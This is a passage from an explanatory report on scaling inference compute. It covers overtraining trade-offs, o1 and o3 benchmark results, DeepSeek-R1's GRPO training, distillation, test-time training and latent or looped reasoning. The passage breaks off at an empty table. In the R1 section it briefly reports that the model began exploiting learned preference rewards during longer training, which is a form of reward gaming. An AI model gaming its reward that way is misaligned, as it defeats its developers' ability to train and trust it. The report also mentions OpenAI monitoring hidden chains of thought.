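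L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

with constants fitted to over 400 training runs. The study minimized loss for a given amount of training compute, and practitioners often simplify its result to 20 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and minimized lifetime compute.

By their calculation, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla optimum under this formula, has the same loss as one with 16.4 billion parameters trained on 3.27 trillion. We can add a hypothetical third model that takes a tenth of the 30-billion model's training compute and matches its accuracy by using 28 times as much inference compute per query, the rate for repeated sampling above. If the other two models use 1,000 tokens per query, lifetime compute in units of 10²³ operations is:

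| Queries | Cheaply trained model, many samples | 30 billion parameters | 16.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.45 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 million | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 169 | 8.8 | 6.5 |

The model trained with the least compute is best up to about 155 million queries, and the 30-billion-parameter model is best from there to about 1.5 billion. Beyond that, the 16.4-billion-parameter model is best because it uses 2.7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token than the 30-billion-parameter model, which more than offsets its extra training compute.

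Overtraining, which means training a model on more data than the Chinchilla optimum, can save a larger percentage of dollars than of operations, because generating text often leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of peak speed in training but at 1% when generating. Under that assumption, the cheapest model of the same quality for 5 trillion tokens of use has 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens. It cuts the total cost by 58%, whereas the 16.4-billion-parameter model saves 16% of the operations. Batching many requests together would reduce this difference.

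To check whether small models keep learning for so long, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. At the smallest size, loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the larger models on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and none had leveled off. But formulas fitted to shorter runs overestimated the benefit of additional data, so a small model may need more training than the example assumes.

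Developers have moved towards smaller models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that parameter counts fall by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum for the same training compute.

### Overtraining for repeated sampling

Sardana and colleagues assumed one answer per query. A smaller model also makes each additional attempt cheaper, and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this effect by adding a term for the number of samples k:

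L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g.

They set separate limits on training compute and on inference compute, which they measured as 2Nk, where N is model size and k is the number of samples. Under a fixed inference limit, a larger model can draw fewer samples, so the last term of their formula grows with model size and moves the optimum towards smaller models. The optimal model was even more overtrained under a different formula, which predicts pass@k directly.

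Roberts and colleagues fitted these formulas to models with 5 to 901 million parameters and tested the prediction by training 21 overtrained models. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million and scored 27.3%. With equal budgets, the small model got about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts, and the large one got about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it.

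However, the scores are pass@k, which overstates the value of many weak attempts when nothing can identify the correct one. All the models were far smaller than those in commercial use. In the linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training also makes each later sample more productive, at least until that effect levels off, which is one theoretical reason to train more than a simple split of compute between training and inference suggests.

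### The correction for long outputs

All these calculations use the 2N rule, which is reasonable for solutions of a few hundred tokens, but attention and memory access change the result for models that reason over thousands. Under the 2N rule, a 4-billion-parameter model can write 3.5 times as many tokens as a 14-billion-parameter one for the same compute. Sadhukhan and colleagues instead calculated that 8,000 tokens from the larger model require about the same computing resources as 9,000 from the smaller.

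In tests of Qwen3 models on the 2024 AIME, it was better to increase model size up to about 14 billion parameters before spending compute on longer reasoning or more samples. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from chains of thought longer than 10,000 tokens. The threshold was about 7 billion parameters in another model family, so it isn't the same for all models.

Sparse attention weakens this argument for larger models. Each new token uses only selected parts of the earlier text, so the work grows roughly in proportion to length and small models become competitive again. One practical version matched the accuracy of full attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. Small models may also be better on a personal computer, where reading the parameters from memory can be most of the work. Sadhukhan and colleagues assumed a data center, where many requests share each read.

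### An exchange rate from public test results

Ruiloba Portilla wrote the 2026 analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of MIRI, an AI safety organization. It combines public test results with estimates of training compute, and averages the ten best scores at each level of training compute and token use. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

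Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 factors of ten. But 1.6 million tokens is only 14 times 111,300, which gives a rate of 1.16. Both rates are close to Villalobos and Atkinson's, but they come from one score on one test. They also count tokens instead of operations. If the models with less training were about a third the size, as the Chinchilla rule would suggest, 14 times the tokens would take less than five times the operations by the 2N rule. The averages mix models from different developers and dates, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

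OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, because they came out on the same day and the larger used about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens, so longer reasoning widened the gap. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains comes from only two reasoning-effort settings.

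Inference compute stops substituting for training compute when additional tokens no longer raise the score. Ruiloba Portilla found these plateaus in models from every release period, although newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching one. The data cover single runs, so they don't show how much further repeated sampling could raise scores. The experiments with 10,000 samples per problem showed that it can raise them much further with a reliable checker, but on the hardest bin of problems in Snell and colleagues' study, even 256 samples and a learned verifier achieved little.

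## Late 2024: models trained to reason at length

Repeated sampling finds correct solutions that a model rarely writes on its first attempt, and an automatic check can pick them out. A developer can do this sampling once, during training, and teach the model to write such solutions on the first attempt. Game-playing programs had already learned from their own search in this way, using a method called expert iteration. From 2022 researchers applied this method to chains of thought, and by late 2024 that work had led to models that reason for thousands of tokens before they answer.

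### Fine-tuning on the samples that worked

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, about ten worked examples, and thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Given the examples, GPT-J generated a chain of thought and an answer for each question. A program kept the chains that ended in the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them. The fine-tuned model then answered the questions again to produce the next training set, and the loop continued until accuracy stopped rising.

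The loop stalls because a question the model keeps getting wrong never enters the training set. Zelikman and colleagues partly fixed this by putting the correct answer in the prompt and asking for a chain of reasoning that leads to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the chain as if the model had found it unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy was 36.6% with the worked examples alone, 68.8% after the plain loop and 72.5% with hints. A GPT-3 model 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made just another 0.5% of the training questions usable.

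The filter also keeps some faulty reasoning, since a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature to get more correct answers made the models worse, because more of those answers came from faulty reasoning.

STaR took one solution per question in each round. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) sampled 32 for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. Its method, ReST-EM, keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. It then fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats the process. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 gained 6.3 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS when giving a single greedy answer per problem. Its MATH accuracy with a vote among 64 answers also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8%. Training on the model's own solutions worked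 better than training on human ones, even with one solution per problem from each source.

These gains levelled off after two or three rounds. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but MATH test accuracy rose only from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third, and on APPS the second round lowered the test score. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. Both methods also discard wrong solutions instead of learning from them.

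### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a long chain of thought. It reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break down hard steps and try another approach when one failed. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the model's size. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the full version because it wanted to monitor reasoning that it hadn't trained to look acceptable, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

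The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems when it gave one answer per problem. Accuracy rises steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with inference compute in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, so readers can't calculate the slopes.

OpenAI reported o1's AIME scores for different numbers of samples. The model scored 74% with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000, a gain of about 6 points for each tenfold increase in samples. The older GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one sample and 13.4% with a vote among 64, so voting alone couldn't make up for the difference between the models.

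Choosing among samples remained a bottleneck. A version of o1 with further training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, and would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

### Were the returns disappointing?

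Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's January 2025 essay on logarithmic charts, thought many people had misread o1's results. OpenAI's chart has the same shape as Brown and colleagues' charts for repeated sampling, so it can't show whether o1 used its compute better than brute force. Ord guessed that o1 did, but wanted developers to plot their models, brute force and human performance on one chart.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains data for part of that comparison. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting among 16 of its answers barely improved that score while using about 11,400 tokens in total. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, and voting is a weaker method than Ord's brute force, which is scored by coverage. Still, the size of the gap suggests that long reasoning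 uses tokens much more effectively than voting does.

One reply to Ord is that logarithmic returns are normal for scaling. OpenAI's chart for training compute has the same shape, and so do Jones's results for Hex. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes the optimistic view that o1's chart shows a new scaling law for trading inference compute for better decisions. The curve's shape is normal, but the extra inference cost recurs with every question, so a lot depends on how fast the price of a given level of performance falls.

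### o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, came with prices. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. They are easy for most people, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of a preview version of o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public:

| Compute setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per sample | Score | Cost per puzzle |
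|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | about 56,000 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High | 1,024 | about 56,000 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates based on the later o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The samples were equally long in both settings, so all the extra compute went into drawing more of them. Using about 170 times the compute added 11.8 points, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase, which is close to o1's rate on AIME.

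OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knows how much that helped. The version it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

Ord pointed out that the high setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 result on the same chart, so the jump in score was weak evidence of progress at a fixed cost. He estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold drop would take five years. The cost actually fell much faster. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of what the o3 preview had cost a year earlier.

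ARC-AGI-1 is now nearly solved. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 98.5% for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored below 3%, and GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. Small systems have improved too. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). GPT-6.2 has also reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules, though with a special test setup.

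### How DeepSeek trained R1

ARC Prize speculated that o3 ran an explicit search over chains of thought, guided by a second model, much as AlphaZero searches over moves. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason at length without such a search.

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program checked correctness by comparing mathematical answers with known ones or by running tests on code. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Neither part depended on the content or length of the reasoning.

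For each question, R1-Zero wrote a group of 16 answers. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If A, the advantage, is positive, the update makes the tokens of that answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. In a smaller group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

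| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | A for a correct answer | A for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

The method strongly reinforces a rare correct answer in a group and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from them. The method therefore still can't learn from a question the model never solves, but unlike STaR and ReST-EM, it does learn from wrong answers to questions the model sometimes solves.

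The model changes slightly between writing the answers and learning from them. GRPO therefore uses ρ, the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D.

The clip function keeps ρ within the two limits, and D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. If A is 2.65 and ε is 0.2, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain, which limits how much one lucky answer can change the model in a single update. DeepSeek used a looser ε of 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because a tight limit stopped many tokens from contributing. It also set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started.

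An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is especially hard when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO does not need this second network because its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt.

### Longer answers without a reward for length

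R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and a vote among 16 answers reached 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, probably because longer reasoning left room to check and correct mistakes, which made a right answer more likely, and the reward did not penalize extra tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

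DeepSeek describes this as self-evolution, but its own choices contributed. It raised the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The word "wait", which DeepSeek presents as a sign of an "aha moment", also became much more common after about step 8,000. V3-Base's training data included a lot of mathematical reasoning from the web, some of it written by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so some improvement was possible without examples from earlier reasoning models.

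R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of tidied-up chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. A second round of fine-tuning included writing and other general tasks, and a final stage of reinforcement learning added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer training. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3-Base.

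### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. This is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output. For comparison, DeepSeek trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
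|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning on every test and, once R1 existed, needed far less compute. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. In DeepSeek's early experiments, direct reinforcement learning on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good chains of reasoning that a model already sometimes produces, and distillation removes that limit by training the model on R1's chains.

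Training a model to reason at length may take very few examples. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from a Google reasoning model. They then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. To end the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that normally closes it, which makes the model give an answer. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work.

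Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains flattened after about six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into loops. Developers train later models with a reasoning-effort setting that provides this kind of control.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should match the trained one given enough samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training. The trained models were better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and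 mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples.

The curves would cross if, for example, the base model solved question A in 10% of attempts and question B in 1%, and training changed these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy with one attempt would rise from 5.5% to 45%, but pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern as training progressed. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

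Yue and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so they read its chains for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25. Training also makes a model's samples less varied, but raising the temperature to restore variety didn't close the gap. They had weaker evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. A model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k, so they concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning does not.

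Critics replied that the training runs were too short and too narrow. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, many of them trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. It solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and by that measure the trained models stayed ahead at large k. Lucky answers are less of a concern in programming, where passing all the tests by chance is very unlikely. ReST-EM is another counterexample, since it raised PaLM 2's pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tried.

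*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its experiments used synthetic problems and controlled what each model had seen before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do, but not when the model had already mastered them.

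The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* presents a theoretical model in which training makes later samples more productive, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples per question from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, and found that it still never solved some questions. Without the same measurement from before the model's reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether training caused those gaps.

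The distinction also matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The model has learned no new steps, but its chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in a million to 12%. The base model could in principle complete the task too, but it would need about a million samples on average, which is impractical.

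## Late 2024 onwards: test-time training and latent reasoning

Reasoning models such as R1 use extra inference compute by generating more tokens, and their parameters stay fixed while they answer. Two other methods use extra compute without a longer chain of thought. Test-time training updates the model's parameters on data derived from the problem it is about to solve. Latent reasoning runs more computation in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, before the model generates any text.

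### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Each ARC puzzle demonstrates its rule with two to seven pairs of input and output grids. A language model usually receives these demonstrations only in its prompt. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) also trained the model on them.

If a puzzle has four demonstrations, the method sets one aside and has the model predict its output from the other three. Doing this with each demonstration in turn gives four practice puzzles. Reordering the demonstrations gives more, and so does rotating, flipping or recoloring all the grids in the same way. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice puzzles for each original puzzle.

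The training changes only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which adds a correction B·A to each large parameter matrix W, where B and A are much thinner matrices. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 64, B and A together have about 524,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each puzzle gets its own adapter, trained from the original model.

The adapted model then solves several transformed versions of the puzzle, and software reverses the transformations on its answers. A first vote keeps the three most common answers for each type of transformation. A second vote keeps the two most common overall, because ARC allows two attempts.

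On 80 puzzles, test-time training made a 1-billion-parameter model solve about six times as many as before. Akyürek and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change to the training | Solved puzzles lost |
|---|---|
| No rotated, flipped or recolored versions | 55% |
| Single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 38% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 24% |
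| No training on the outputs of the other demonstrations | about 10% |

On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, training and voting together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% with another group's model, and about 62% when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles. People average 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on puzzles that were not public.

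The method also helps on tasks other than visual puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, without using transformations or voting. Training on ten examples per task gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 50.5% when the model only read the examples in its prompt. But accuracy on evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

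Training once on 250 practice puzzles, including the backward pass, takes at least as many operations as reading 500 prompts of that length, and this training must be repeated for each new puzzle.

### Variants of a single theorem

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses test-time training on a far larger scale. It normally uses a tree search guided by a 3-billion-parameter network. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes what AlphaProof does when that search fails.

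A Gemini model first writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then builds on the most promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these along with the original theorem, and trains on every proof or disproof that Lean accepts. The network can therefore learn from easier variants while it still fails on the theorem itself, whereas STaR and GRPO give a model nothing to learn from on a question it never solves.

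The table shows results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, a university competition. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Method | Average compute per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
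| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last two rows used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search, though Hubert and colleagues present them as gains beyond what search alone can achieve. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, extending search to 500 TPU-days would have gained 12 of the 15 points that training on variants added on the IMO problems, and 13 or 14 of the 17 on the Putnam. Search often levels off, so training on variants may well be better, but these results don't show by how much.

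At an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, 500 TPU-days of test-time training would cost $12,000 per problem. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, the same compute as 160 problems at this rate. Each of its solutions at the 2024 IMO took two to three days of test-time training. It failed on both combinatorics problems, and combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past IMO problems, at 20.3% compared with 72.6% for algebra.

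### Learning from majority votes

AlphaProof can train on its own attempts because Lean checks them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried reinforcement learning on test questions without a checker. The method samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. It then trains the model with GRPO on 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

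When trained this way on each benchmark's questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. The AIME run made 80 passes over the questions, with about 5,120 sampled answers per problem in total.

Some of these gains probably came more from better-presented answers than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 25.9%, below its score on problems of medium difficulty, and wrote an average of 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and wrote an average of 624 tokens, so it had apparently learned to finish its answers. Models that could already reason well also improved, and this objection applies less to them. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

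The model can train itself to repeat a common mistake. Suppose that 6 of 32 answers give the same wrong number, 2 are right, and the other 24 are all different. The shared wrong number wins the vote, so training treats it as correct. GRPO gives each of those six answers an advantage of +2.08 and all the others, including the two right ones, −0.48. The update makes the shared error more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Majority voting without training would also return the wrong number, but the model could still find the right one in later samples.

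Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less harm than one might expect. Early in the AIME run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most answers that differed from the majority were wrong and rightly received 0. This figure is too reassuring, because in the example 24 of the 32 rewards are correct, yet every answer that receives a 1 is wrong. A better argument is that improvement on questions with a correct majority carries over to other questions. Training on one benchmark raised scores on others, and in a run on problems from another mathematics contest, the model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. But this transfer needs some correct majorities to start from. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards.

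### One very good solution

Reinforcement learning normally aims for good answers on average, but some problems, such as finding a faster algorithm, require only one good answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover for such problems. The method trains a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b on a single problem over 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. A program scores each attempt, for example by how fast its code runs.

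TTT-Discover changes two parts of standard reinforcement learning. The first is the objective, which replaces the average reward R with

log(average of e^(βR)),

where a larger β puts more weight on the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. Measured against the average reward, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. With β at 2 they are −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10, so training now discourages the two mediocre attempts as well. TTT-Discover adjusts β during the run, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little signal later.

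Second, attempts improve on earlier solutions instead of starting from scratch. The rule for choosing which solution to start from is much like AlphaGo Zero's, but it scores each solution by the best result that came from it rather than the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both changes on a kernel, a program that performs a core calculation on a GPU. Every version drew 25,600 samples. The best human entry in a public competition took 1,371 microseconds.

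| Method | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, no training | 5,352 |
| Training with the new objective, no reuse of solutions | 5,274 |
| Reuse of solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| Reuse, training on average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse, training with the new objective | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions accounts for most of the improvement, and ordinary reinforcement learning adds little. The method beats the best human only when it uses the new objective. Each result comes from a single run. All versions used the same number of samples, but those with training also needed compute for the updates.

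A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. The method lowered the best known upper bound in a number theory problem posed by Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but 25,600 independent samples from the same model also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906. TTT-Discover narrowly outscored the winner of a past programming contest. It did not improve the record for another mathematical inequality or beat the best human entry for a second kernel.

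The method needs a score that distinguishes better solutions from worse ones, so it doesn't yet work on problems where an attempt only passes or fails. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses less compute by training only a small model, which generates high-level changes for a larger model to carry out.

### Feeding back a hidden state

Each token a language model writes keeps only a little of the information in the hidden state that produced it. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, whereas even the smallest GPT-2 has a hidden state of 768 numbers. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, proposed Coconut, which skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. They call each of these states a continuous thought. Producing one takes about as much computation as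 producing a token, so Coconut saves compute only if it needs fewer steps.

Training starts with ordinary written solutions. In later stages, continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The model learns only to predict the remaining text, so its thoughts don't have to encode the sentences they replaced. Training is hard to run in parallel because each thought depends on the one before.

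Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ProsQA, logic questions that require finding a path through a network of statements such as "every A is a B". A model that wrote out its reasoning often committed to a wrong branch and then invented a link to complete the path. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning, and its accuracy rose as it used more continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues explain this as a breadth-first search, in which one hidden state can represent several possible next steps while the model gradually rules some out.

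The continuous thoughts may contribute less than that explanation suggests. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *BDH-CQ* that, in the Coconut study's control experiments, staged training alone produced much of the gain on logic tasks. As its written steps are gradually removed, a model may learn to do more of the computation in its ordinary layers.

Latent reasoning also lacks the random sampling that makes chains of thought differ between runs. Repeating a run of continuous thoughts on the same question gives the same result, so voting across runs doesn't help unless the developer adds randomness elsewhere.

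### Repeating the same layers

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, gets more computation out of each token by passing its hidden states through the same block of layers several times. If the model has a input layers, b repeated layers and c output layers, then k loops run

a + k·b + c

layers per token. The number of parameters stays the same, and the arithmetic grows in a straight line with k.

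Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, an early language model of this kind, in 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it improved on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops, at which point it used about as much compute as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Ouro, also from 2025, has no separate input and output layers and repeats its whole stack, so two loops take twice the compute of one. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists many successors, including some that convert ordinary pretrained models into looped ones.

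Early looped models performed poorly when they ran only one loop. On easy science questions, Huginn scored 34.9% with one loop, compared with 46.4% for a similar model without loops. Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) mostly removed this disadvantage in *One Model to Loop Them All*. In their model, each loop moves the state a learned part of the way towards the block's output instead of replacing the state with that output. They also mixed different loop counts within each training update.

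At Nvidia, they applied the recipe to a 4-billion-parameter model with 52 layers, 24 of them in the loop. They then trained Koi-4B, a second model of the same design, for longer and taught it to write chains of thought. Koi-4B's score in the table is an estimate of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and agent tasks.

| Loops | Layers run per token | First model, average of ten tests | Koi-4B, index | Koi-4B, tokens written relative to one loop |
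|---|---|---|---|---|
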